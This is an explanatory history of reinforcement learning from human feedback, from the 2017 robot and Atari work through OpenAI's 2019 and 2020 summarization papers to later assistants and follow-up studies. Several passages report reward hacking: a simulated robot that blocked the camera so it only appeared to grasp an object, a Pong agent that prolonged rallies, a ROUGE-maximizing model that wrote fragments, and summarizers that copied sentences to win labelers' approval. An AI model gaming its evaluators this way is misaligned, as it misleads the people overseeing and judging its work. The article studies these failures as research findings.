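# OpenAI's 2019–2020 preference fine-tuning of language models and the assistants descended from it

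## Background: language models, learned rewards and the six systems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. People see two or more outputs for the same input and pick the best one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any output, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that score well. OpenAI applied the method to language models in two papers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used it to make a model continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) covered only summarization and produced summaries that people preferred to the human-written reference summaries. Between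 December 2021 and September 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind published four more systems, all assistants of some kind, built with similar methods.

### What a language model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next in a body of text. This body of text can be enormous because nobody has to label it. Ziegler and colleagues started from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

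A pretrained model can do some tasks without further training if the prompt makes the right continuation likely. Reddit users often end a long post with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a one-line summary, so to get a summary, Ziegler and colleagues added "TL;DR" after a post and had the model continue the text.

The trick is fragile because the most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, learned in the same way, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) contrasts its training to predict the next word with the task a user wants done. In OpenAI's example, someone asks for the moon landing to be explained to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replies with similar requests, such as to explain gravity or the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable guess at what might follow on a web page, perhaps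 a page of exercises. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting words was "very different" from safely doing what the user wants.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training a pretrained model on examples of the outputs they want, such as Reddit posts paired with good summaries. The objective is still to predict the next token, but all the examples are now of the target task. This helps a great deal, and several of the later systems begin with it.

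The objective also falls short of what people want, for three reasons that Stiennon and colleagues give. It does not weight errors by importance, so it does not distinguish a made-up fact from an unexpected synonym. It pushes the model to give some probability to every example in the data, including the bad ones. Finally, the model always continues a human's words during training but continues its own in use, so an early mistake leads into text unlike anything it trained on, and the errors accumulate.

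### Maximizing a metric instead

If imitation is the wrong target, developers can choose a score for the finished output and train the model to raise it. In summarization the usual score was ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), a family of measures that Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) introduced. Each measure counts what a machine's summary has in common with one or more human-written reference summaries, such as single words, runs of words, or word pairs. Once the references exist, scoring needs no human reader. However, a nonsensical summary can share many words with the reference, and an excellent one can share few.

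Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, found that training a model to maximize such a score can make its summaries less readable. They trained one summarizer of news articles to imitate reference summaries, another to maximize ROUGE, and a third on a mixture of the two objectives. The ROUGE-trained model scored highest on ROUGE-1, the single-word version of the measure, with 41.16 against 38.30 for the imitation-trained model. But when five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles for readability on a scale of 1 to 10, the ROUGE-trained model averaged 4.18 and the imitation-trained model 6.76.

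One of the paper's examples, a summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, shows a problem with each objective. The ROUGE-trained model's summary scores 50 but contains fragments like "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." The imitation-trained model's summary reads better but scores only 41.58, and it ends with a claim about Button in Azerbaijan that looks invented. Training on both objectives made the summaries more readable. The mixed model scored 39.87 on ROUGE-1 and 7.04 for readability, the highest readability score of the models compared. This suggests that a crude score can be useful as long as something else keeps the text close to ordinary language.

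The two OpenAI papers also contain evidence against ROUGE. Ziegler and colleagues found that their model trained only on human choices scored lower on ROUGE than an ordinary supervised model, on both Reddit posts and news articles. Yet their labelers (the people paid to make the judgments) preferred the model trained on human choices for 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. ROUGE and the labelers were clearly measuring different things, but this does not prove ROUGE wrong and the labelers right, since these labelers turned out to favor copied sentences.

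Stiennon and colleagues got a cleaner result in 2020. On pairs of summaries from their supervised models, ROUGE matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time. On pairs from the better model, which was trained on human feedback, the match fell to about 50%, no better than chance. When they sampled many summaries and picked the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they picked with a learned reward model.

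### Reinforcement learning on text

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained (the policy) acts in some situation and receives a number (the reward). The algorithm then makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. It does not depend on how the reward was produced, so the same algorithm works with a word-overlap count or a human opinion.

When reinforcement learning is applied to text, the situation is a prompt, such as a Reddit post to summarize. The policy is the language model, and each token it writes is an action. The episode ends when the output is complete, and only then does the model get a reward. A forty-token summary therefore gets a single reward for all forty actions.

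Paulus, Xiong and Socher used a simple version. For each article, the model writes two summaries, one by sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities and one by always taking the most likely token. If the sampled summary scores higher, the algorithm raises the probability of every token in it, including tokens that didn't help the score. If it scores lower, the algorithm reduces all of those probabilities. Over many articles, the changes to tokens that don't affect the score average out, and tokens that tend to appear in high-scoring summaries become more likely. The OpenAI papers instead use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

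This training takes many episodes. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million in a typical training run, but they could collect only about 60,000 human judgments for their largest summarization models. People cannot supply the reward directly for that many episodes.

### Learning the reward from short clips

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already faced this shortage outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to use human judgment to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, which may need thousands of hours of experience. They had people judge a small sample of the behavior and trained a network to judge the rest.

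Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in its simulated world and trained by reinforcement learning on predicted rewards. The software showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behavior, and the person marked one as better, called them equal or declined to compare. A network that DeepMind (2017) called the reward predictor learned from the choices collected so far and supplied the policy's rewards. The people comparing clips did not need to be experts. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences and then took three to five seconds per pair.

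One reason to ask people for comparisons rather than absolute scores is that, as Christiano and colleagues found, people give comparisons much more consistently, especially on the robot tasks. In a separate test with simulated judges, predicting comparisons also worked much better than predicting scores on those tasks. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

To test the method, Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward from the agent and used it only for grading. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human choices per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 choices per game. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard algorithm because labelers rewarded any progress toward passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short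 clips of that game are hard to judge. Each result with real human feedback comes from a single run, and one of the researchers did the labeling for two of the robot tasks. The results are therefore good evidence that the method works, but weak evidence of exactly how well. They are still impressive given how little human feedback they required. In the abstract of the conference version, Christiano and colleagues reported that a human had to judge about 0.1% of the agent's interactions.

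The best-known result came from a task with no true reward to compare with. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 choices made in under an hour. Members of the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting flip was less elegant, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

Two failures in this early work matter for what came later. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the judgments at the start of training, the predictor had no data on the behavior the policy developed afterward. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The other failure came from the limits of human judgment. OpenAI reported that a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that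 it only appeared to be grasping it. The team fixed this case by adding visual cues to help people judge depth.

### The recipe in four steps

Games and robots leave out most of what people care about when they talk to a machine. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the team behind the first of the two language papers gave this as the reason for moving to text. What they built, and what the 2020 paper refined, comes down to four steps:

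1. Sample outputs. Take prompts from the task at hand and have a language model write several outputs for each.
2. Collect comparisons. Show labelers the outputs for one prompt and have them pick the best.
3. Fit a reward model. Take a language model, replace its final layer so that it produces a single number in place of token probabilities, and train it to give the outputs that labelers chose higher numbers than the ones they passed over.
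4. Optimize the policy. Train the language model by reinforcement learning to write outputs that the reward model scores highly, minus a KL penalty, an amount that grows as the policy's probabilities drift away from those of a frozen starting model.

The cycle can then repeat with samples from the improved policy, which guards against the Pong failure. The penalty in the last step was not part of the 2017 method. The 2017 agents began by acting at random and had no skill to lose, but a language model starts out fluent, and the reward model was trained only on text roughly like the starting model's. The scraps about Lewis Hamilton are an example of what an optimizer can find outside that range.

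### The six systems

Four later systems use some form of this recipe. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) looks things up in a text-only web browser and writes a paragraph-length answer with references. InstructGPT, from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), applies the recipe to the full range of requests that OpenAI's customers typed in. Anthropic's unnamed assistant comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). DeepMind's Sparrow, from *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), answers questions in conversation and can back its claims with search results.

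| System | Date | Laboratory | Base model (parameters) | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 paper (Ziegler and colleagues) | September 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 (774 million) | Continuing stories in a set style; summarizing |
| 2020 paper (Stiennon and colleagues) | September 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3-style models (1.3 and 6.7 billion) | Summarizing Reddit posts |
| WebGPT (Nakano and colleagues) | December 2021 | OpenAI | GPT-3 (760 million, 13 and 175 billion) | Long answers to questions, using a text browser |
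| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | March 2022 | OpenAI | GPT-3 (1.3, 6 and 175 billion) | Following written instructions of any kind |
| Anthropic's assistant (Bai and colleagues) | April 2022 | Anthropic | Its own models (13 million to 52 billion) | Open-ended helpful and harmless dialogue |
| Sparrow (Glaese and colleagues) | September 2022 | DeepMind | Chinchilla with a dialogue prompt (70 billion) | Information-seeking dialogue |

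The dates in the table are those of the papers, and the work may be older. OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in January 2022, two months before the paper, after more than a year of beta testing with customers. The base models also differ widely in size and origin, so greater capability alone does not show that an assistant lower in the table had a better training method.

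## The 2019 experiments: story continuations and summaries that copied

Ziegler and colleagues applied preference fine-tuning to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on two tasks of continuing stories in a set style and two of summarizing. The model did well on the style tasks with only 5,000 comparisons. But on summarization, which used 60,000, it learned to copy sentences out of the text, and labelers preferred these copied sentences to summaries that people had written.

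### Continuing a story

Before reinforcement learning, the team trained GPT-2 further on BookCorpus, a large collection of books, so the starting model already wrote passable fiction. Each prompt was an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, and the model added 24 more. Labelers from the company Scale AI read each excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one in the sentiment task, or the most "vividly descriptive" one in the descriptiveness task.

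The instructions were short. For sentiment, labelers had to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator as well as the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. For descriptiveness, they had to count only physical details, such as how a scene looks, sounds or smells. Labelers also studied about 50 comparisons that the researchers had made, so the written rules do not fully define the task. The rules did not require labelers to judge whether a continuation fit the story. For that, Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty, which kept the model close to ordinary fiction while the reward favored a particular style.

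A cut-off sentence is hard to judge, so labelers saw only continuations with a period between the 16th and 24th tokens, trimmed at that period. During reinforcement learning, a continuation with no period in that range got a fixed reward of −1.

For the main results, labelers compared only the starting model's outputs, before any reinforcement learning. The team then tested the tuned model on 1,024 new excerpts. For each excerpt, three labelers saw two continuations from the tuned model and two from the untuned one in random order, and the majority vote decided which model won. The tuned model won 88% to 12% on sentiment and 86% to 14% on descriptiveness.

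In one excerpt, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. In the untuned model's continuations, the visitors introduce themselves or ask for an officer. In all three of the tuned model's continuations, the constable smiles, and in one he is "obviously pleased to see them." The tuned continuations are coherent, cheerful and follow from the excerpt, but they are a bit monotonous. The paper prints nine sentiment samples from this model, and in seven of them someone smiles or has a great smile.

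The team also ran a harder comparison, against a model tuned for positivity without human comparisons. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used its score as the reward. Labelers preferred the model tuned on human comparisons by 77% to 23%. The samples suggest that the classifier rewarded language suited to reviews rather than to the story. In a tense scene between two characters, Ailia and Gunnar, the classifier-trained model has someone declare "I love this whole room," while the model tuned on human comparisons has Gunnar smile at Ailia. Like ROUGE in summarization, the classifier's score approximated what the researchers wanted, but 5,000 direct human judgments worked better.

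Using more than 5,000 comparisons hardly helped. A model trained on 20,000 beat the one trained on 5,000 by only 52% to 48% on sentiment and 53% to 47% on descriptiveness. Collecting comparisons throughout training, on the model's latest outputs, made no clear difference either. Quality dropped only with fewer than 5,000 comparisons, and for sentiment 2,500 still gave good results. Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier work in which a pretrained model learned to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples. If a model has already learned to tell cheerful text from gloomy text during pretraining, the comparisons only need to indicate which one people want.

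These win rates have no error bars. Chance differences between training runs were probably the biggest source of variation, and the team had no estimate of its size. The labelers who judged the final models also came from the same pool as those who supplied the training data, which Ziegler and colleagues called "perilous." Such a test shows that the model learned what these labelers reward, which may not be what the researchers intended. For cheerful sentences the two probably differ little, and readers can check the samples themselves.

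Hugging Face, a company that maintains open-source machine-learning software, rebuilt the training procedure four years later. Its 2023 write-up, *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reports nearly identical learning curves from the original code and the new version on both style tasks. Some of OpenAI's data was corrupted or missing by then, so the team substituted similar datasets. The matching curves confirm that others can reproduce the training, but they don't measure how much people like the output.

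### A simulated labeler

Human judges provide no true reward to check against, so an 88% win rate doesn't show how much a model loses by learning from a limited number of comparisons. To measure this loss, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labelers with the Amazon review classifier. They defined the true reward as the classifier's log odds that a text was positive, and had a simulated labeler always choose the continuation with the highest score. They trained one set of models directly on the true reward and the others on a reward model learned from a limited number of the simulated labeler's choices.

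With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, training on the learned reward did nearly as well as training on the true one. This test used a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which took little enough compute to train five times per setting. Early in training, the learned reward sometimes produced faster progress than the true one, as Christiano and colleagues had seen in their games and robot tasks.

The figure of 20,000 to 60,000 isn't directly comparable to the 5,000 comparisons that were enough for human judges, because the two experiments measure different things and use models of different sizes. The simulated test measures the exact reward, so any shortfall shows up, while a labeler choosing between two cheerful sentences may not notice that one could have been slightly more cheerful.

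Knowing the true reward also allowed the team to work out the best possible policy. For a prompt x and a continuation y, the optimal probability is proportional to

ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β),

where ρ is the starting model, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. In other words, the best policy keeps the starting model's probabilities but multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the reward. If one continuation scores higher than another by exactly β, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The team estimated how much reward this policy would earn by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them. After two million episodes, the length of the main experiments, the trained policies still fell well short of the optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap, so part of the shortfall came from stopping the optimizer early.

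The simulated labeler is unrealistically good because it applies a single fixed standard, never gets tired and has no reason to hurry. The test shows that a model can learn from a consistent judge's comparisons, but human labelers often disagreed with each other and with the researchers, which caused problems on the summarization tasks.

### Summarizing posts and articles

The Reddit posts came from the TL;DR dataset, which uses the users' own one-line summaries as references. The news articles came from CNN/Daily Mail, a standard summarization dataset. The software cut each text to 500 tokens, added the "TL;DR" cue and let the model write up to 75 tokens. Labelers again chose the best of four outputs. Their instructions, which did not mention copying, defined a good summary as one that is useful, makes sense on its own and accurately states the important points. A bad summary includes information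 that isn't in the text or, for news, quotations that don't appear there word for word.

The main model started from plain GPT-2 and learned only from 60,000 human comparisons, without training on human-written summaries. Labelers made these comparisons throughout training as the model changed. The team tested it against untuned GPT-2, a supervised model trained to imitate the reference summaries, and a model given supervised training and then human feedback. They also included lead-3, a method that copies the first three sentences of the text.

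For each pair of methods, three labelers judged summaries of 1,024 texts and the majority decided. They preferred the main model to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found this result worrisome. The model was unlikely to be far better than people at summarizing, since it lost to lead-3, winning only 45% of the time on Reddit and 40% on news.

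The model, too, mostly copied, taking 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries word for word from the source. One news article is about a solar-powered plane grounded in China by bad weather during an attempt to fly around the world. The reference summary includes this and the plane's purpose, which is to prove the power of renewable energy. The model's summary consists of the article's first two sentences.

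The table below collects these results, using sentence counts from OpenAI's post about the work. Each cell lists the Reddit figure first and the news figure second.

| Source of the summaries | Sentences copied whole | Accurate summaries out of 30 | How often labelers preferred the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model (human feedback only) | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | – |
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
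| Supervised model | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Combined model (supervised, then human feedback) | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| Lead-3 | all | not checked | 45% / 40% |
| Human-written references | 1% / 3% | not checked | 96% / 84% |

The copying was somewhat selective. On Reddit, 28.3% of the model's summaries began with the same three words as the post, but the rate fell to 0.2% for posts that opened with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay." On news, it fell from 77.6% to 1.4% when the article opened with a label and a colon, such as "Winner:". Ziegler and colleagues therefore call the models "smart copiers." Untuned GPT-2 also rarely copied these openings, so the selectivity may come from pretraining. The reward model might have learned little more than to reward copying.

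Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers read 30 summaries per dataset from each of the four models and counted how many made only claims that the source supported. The main model got 26 right on Reddit and 29 on news, while the supervised model got 8 and 19. (The paper's text gives the main model's accuracy as 90% and 95%, which does not quite match these counts.) Thirty is a small sample, but the gap on Reddit is far too large to be chance.

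The other models often paraphrased badly, swapping names or fusing separate statements. In one post, a Reddit user writes that the singer Emma Blackery's music moves them deeply for reasons they can't explain, and later admits to envying her ability. The supervised model's summary says that the user is jealous of the music and doesn't know why. The summary is fluent and plausible, so someone who had only skimmed the post could easily miss the mistake.

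### Two explanations for the copying

The first explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers instructed labelers to penalize false statements but not copied ones. Untuned GPT-2 occasionally copies a sentence, and those summaries tend to be true, so labelers picked them. Reinforcement learning then made copying more common until the model did little else. If this explanation is right, the instructions were at fault, since the labelers followed them.

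Ziegler and colleagues thought this was only part of the reason, because it does not explain why labelers preferred copied text to the human-written references. Lead-3 beat the references 97% to 3% on Reddit and 89% to 11% on news. The researchers disagreed with these choices because they thought the references were accurate and captured the overall message better.

Their second explanation is that labelers were taking a shortcut. Checking whether a paraphrase is faithful takes time, but a copied sentence is easy to spot. Labelers wanted to work fast, and OpenAI's post describes the rule they could follow as "if the summary copies, then select it." A reward model trained on such choices will learn to favor copying, and the policy trained with it will learn to copy.

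The two explanations are compatible, and later evidence supports a mixture. When Stiennon and colleagues returned to the news data in 2020, their labelers also preferred lead-3 to the references, even though the researchers now trained and monitored labelers closely. The team looked at 143 of these judgments and read the labelers' reasons for the 20 in which they had rated lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of the 20 references left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article, probably because the references are highlights from news websites, often written for readers who have already seen the headline. The team concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable. The 2019 labelers may therefore have had good reasons for at least some of their choices on news.

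The case for a shortcut is stronger on Reddit, where Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying did poorly with their labelers. But the comparison is not clean, because they had filtered the posts for quality and kept only those with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The 2019 data included references like "Emma music gud yes very love magic," the user's own summary of the Blackery post, which is worse than three copied sentences.

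Labelers may also have preferred the main model partly because its summaries were often longer and had room for more of the important points. During reinforcement learning, a summary with no line break between the 55th and 75th token got a fixed score of −1, which pushed the model toward summaries of about that length. Many of the Reddit references and supervised summaries in the paper's samples are much shorter, such as "10/10 would watch again," which is the entire supervised summary of a long post about a television series.

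Human feedback did not have to lead to wholesale copying. The combined model also trained on 60,000 comparisons, yet it copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit and 30% on news. The starting models' copying rates cannot explain this, since on Reddit the rates for the untuned and supervised models were about the same, 4% and 3%. The combined model also had the best ROUGE scores of the tuned models on both datasets. But none of the 2019 models both rephrased its source and was reliably accurate. The combined model was accurate only about a third of the time on Reddit and two thirds on news, and labelers clearly preferred the model that copied.

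### What the team concluded

Ziegler and colleagues described their results as mixed and blamed the summarization problems mainly on the quality of the human data. Gathering comparisons during training made it harder to check labelers' work, and the team did not catch the shortcut in time.

Yet this way of collecting data also seemed to produce better summaries. Labelers preferred the main model, trained on 60,000 comparisons, to one whose 60,000 comparisons all came from untuned GPT-2's outputs, by 64% to 36% on Reddit and 65% to 35% on news. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but the 64% in its results table is the safer figure. However, the main model also lost 60% to 40% on Reddit to a version trained on 30,000 comparisons, and it narrowly lost on news to one trained on 15,000. More data should not make a model worse, so differences of this size may be mostly noise between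 training runs.

The team planned to collect future comparisons in batches between training runs, leaving time to check them before training a model on them. They also suggested giving labelers a less ambiguous task, such as describing what is wrong with a summary or proposing a correction. Choosing the best of four flawed summaries means weighing a false statement against a missing point or a clumsy sentence, and even the researchers often disagreed about which to pick. Two people might disagree about a summary's worst problem but still agree that each had found a real one.

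## The 2020 experiment: summaries preferred to the human originals

Stiennon and colleagues tried summarization again in 2020 with larger models and more carefully trained labelers. About 70% of the time, labelers preferred the best model's summaries to those written by Reddit users. The 2019 model had won 96% of such comparisons, mostly with copied sentences. Although lower, the 2020 win rate is more meaningful because the new model mostly wrote its own sentences and was compared with better references.

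### Reddit for training, news for testing

The team again used the TL;DR dataset, which has about three million posts, but removed duplicates, follow-ups to earlier posts, posts on some sensitive topics such as suicide, and posts from any subreddit (topic forum) that a general reader might not understand. They also kept only posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169. Reinforcement learning doesn't use the reference summaries, so they dropped the length rule for that step and used 287,790 posts.

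The length rule was meant to keep length from determining the results of the comparisons, but it also removed many of the worst reference summaries. Summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor, and the reward model later scored the excluded summaries lower on average.

Stiennon and colleagues chose Reddit posts over the more common news dataset because news was too easy to summarize by copying. Lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, already beat the human reference summaries for news. The opening of a Reddit post often contains little of the story. In one post, a woman complains that her boyfriend is neglecting his doctorate and their relationship for a video game, but the first two sentences are a greeting and the statement that their year together "has been great." A labeler gave those sentences 2 out of 7 as a summary. The team therefore trained only on Reddit and used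 the news articles to test whether the skill carried over.

The training procedure differed from the 2019 one in five main ways:

- The models had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters instead of 774 million.
- Every policy started from a model that had already learned to imitate the Reddit summaries. The main 2019 model started from plain GPT-2.
- The team gathered comparisons in large batches between training runs, as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended.
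- Labelers chose between two summaries instead of four.
- The value network, which PPO uses to predict how much reward an unfinished summary will earn, no longer shared parameters with the policy.

With so many changes at once, it is hard to tell which ones mattered most. The team tested the separate value network on its own, which raised rewards, and trained policies at two sizes, but they did not test better labels separately from larger models. They emphasized the labels, while some readers suspected that the larger models mattered more because they learn more from the same number of comparisons. The supervised start probably helped too, since the one 2019 model that began that way copied far less than the main model did.

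### Results on Reddit

The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback beat the reference summaries 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times larger beat them only 43% of the time. The larger model had a slight handicap because the team had trained the supervised models with less precise arithmetic and forgot to correct for this. They estimated that the effect was smaller than that of a 20% increase in model size, so it can't explain the gap.

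Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, against 23% for the human-written reference summaries and 20% for the supervised model of the same size, which was trained to imitate them. Human feedback improved every rating, but it improved coverage the most.

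The copying problem did not return. The team measured copying as the share of a summary's word pairs that also appear in the post in the same order. This share was 46% for the larger feedback model, 49% for its supervised counterpart and 61% for the pretrained model. At 1.3 billion parameters, however, feedback increased copying slightly, from 49% to 53%.

In one of the paper's examples, an 18-year-old asks whether a few dates with a classmate amount to a relationship. The supervised model's summary just repeats the post's title and gets a rating of 2. The feedback model's summary mentions the three dates, his doubts about her interest and his question, and gets a 7. The poster's own summary gets a 6 overall, but only a 4 for accuracy.

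In the second example, a woman with two jobs forgot to give one boss her hours at the other job, so she is not on this week's schedule. The supervised model's summary wrongly describes her as scheduled for the wrong week and got a 3. The feedback model's summary is accurate but omits that the boss is intimidating, and it got a 5. The poster's own summary includes this detail and got a 6.

OpenAI acknowledged that its model had probably not reached human level at summarizing, even though it beat the references, because the references are not the best summaries that people can write. Reddit users write them quickly and for free, often for readers who have the whole post in front of them.

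### How much of the gain is length

Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the feedback models learned to write summaries about as long as the task allowed. To estimate how much this helped, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winner of each comparison from which models wrote the two summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the lengths equal reduced the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's win rate against the references from about 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size, but the feedback model beat the supervised one at every length the team examined.

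The 65% is only an estimate. The regression assumes that extra length helps every model equally, which was clearly false on the news articles. There, an extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of 1.28 points on the seven-point scale for the smaller feedback model, but only 0.14 for the human references. How much of the effect to remove is also debatable, because the task rewarded coverage within a fixed limit. A longer summary can cover more of the post, so using the available space is partly doing the task well.

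### The test on news articles

About two thirds of the Reddit posts concern relationships, and more than half come from one subreddit, r/relationships. A model trained on them might have learned only to summarize requests for dating advice. The news articles were a good test of this because they are more than twice as long and written in a very different style. The models had seen news during pretraining, but none of the human feedback was about news.

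The table below shows the average ratings. T5 is a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, and the other models in the table have 6.7 billion.

| Source of the summaries | Average length (characters) | Overall quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| Pretrained only, with examples in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| Human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
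| Human-written references | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |

On news articles, the feedback model nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news summaries, with summaries little more than half as long. The supervised Reddit model scored slightly below the pretrained one, so imitating Reddit summaries did not help on news. This is good evidence that the policy learned something general about summarizing from the comparisons. Every model still scored below lead-3, a baseline that copies the article's first three sentences.

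OpenAI went further and reported that its model beats the human references on news once length is taken into account. This result depends on the method of adjustment. If the model's ratings kept rising with length at the measured rate, its summaries would score about 6.5 at the length of the references. But hardly any of its summaries were close to that length, so this estimate extends the trend far beyond the data. If the references were instead shortened to the model's average length, their own much weaker trend would put them at about 5.35, still slightly ahead of the model.

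Some of the news summaries also contained errors. One article describes how an airline removed a family from a plane because their toddler would not sit still. The smaller feedback model's summary added that the incident "was later determined to have been justified." Judging by the other summaries, this was only the airline's view.

### Cost and the missing baseline

Fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days. OpenAI also hired about 80 contractors to compare summaries, which took thousands of hours. OpenAI argued that this was still cheaper than using a larger model, since a small model trained on human feedback beat a supervised model ten times its size. That is plausible for computing costs, especially if many people use the model, but the argument doesn't include the cost of the labelers' time.

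In the time they spent comparing summaries, labelers could have written thousands of careful ones for a supervised model to imitate, but the team did not try this because it would have cost too much. The supervised models learned from summaries written by Reddit users, while the feedback models also learned from trained, paid labelers. The results therefore can't separate the benefit of comparisons from the benefit of better human data.

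Later evidence on this is only partial. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) reports that models trained with up to 5,000 pieces of written human feedback on summaries did at least as well as models fine-tuned on human-written summaries. This suggests feedback can compete with demonstrations, but written comments carry much more information than a choice between two summaries.

Critics at the time also objected that the labelers who judged the final summaries came from the same group that had supplied the training comparisons, a problem Ziegler and colleagues had warned about in 2019. The main answer is that labelers agreed with the researchers on 73% of the final comparisons, as often as they agreed with each other, so the model did not just learn quirks that only the labelers shared. However, the researchers had trained the labelers to judge as they did, so the result shows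 that the summaries are good by the researchers' standard, which most readers would probably accept for summaries.

Another objection was that reinforcement learning might be unnecessary. Pretrained models had become fluent by predicting the next token, which takes less compute and is more stable to train. Perhaps labelers could mark the bad words in a summary, and the model could learn directly to make them less likely. One reply was that this is a kind of reinforcement learning, with a reward at each token instead of one at the end. The method would also work poorly for omissions, since a summary can miss the main point without containing a wrong word.

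### What others did with the comparisons

OpenAI released the 64,832 comparisons behind its final reward models in its *summarize-from-feedback* repository, and other researchers have since used them to study such questions. The release also includes which model wrote each summary, a code for the labeler, the labeler's confidence and any notes they made on the summaries before reading the post. The collection is rather haphazard because the team had no systematic plan for which models to sample from. In more than 40% of the comparisons, one of the two summaries is the Reddit user's own.

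The labeler codes let researchers study people individually. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) trained personalized reward models for the five labelers with the most comparisons. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) used the comparisons to simulate groups of users with conflicting tastes. The second paper's counts also show that the dataset, which many researchers treat as "human preferences", depends heavily on a few people. Of the training comparisons between summaries from supervised models, the 40 most active labelers made 38,065, and ten of them made 23,299.

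A later paper, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), examines whether the reward model is needed at all. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method, skips it and trains the policy directly to favor the outputs that people preferred. The paper points out that DPO should be hard to beat. A reward model learns only from the comparisons, so it can't add information they lack, and it may lose some. The paper also proves that the two approaches lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, including perfect optimization and a reward model that can express exactly the same preferences as the policy.

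They then tested this on the TL;DR comparisons with Pythia, a family of open models. Both approaches started from the same supervised model and used the same DPO training rule. The first trained the policy directly on the human comparisons. In the second, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. The second approach produced clearly better summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. It even improved a policy that had already finished training on the human comparisons, without new human data.

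Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply made training easier. They favor the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. If so, the comparisons are enough to learn a fairly simple standard of quality, and the policy only has to search for summaries that meet it. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the same size as the policy. The study is therefore good evidence for learning a reward model and applying it to fresh samples, as Stiennon and colleagues did. But it doesn't show that PPO is needed, since neither of the approaches it compared used PPO.

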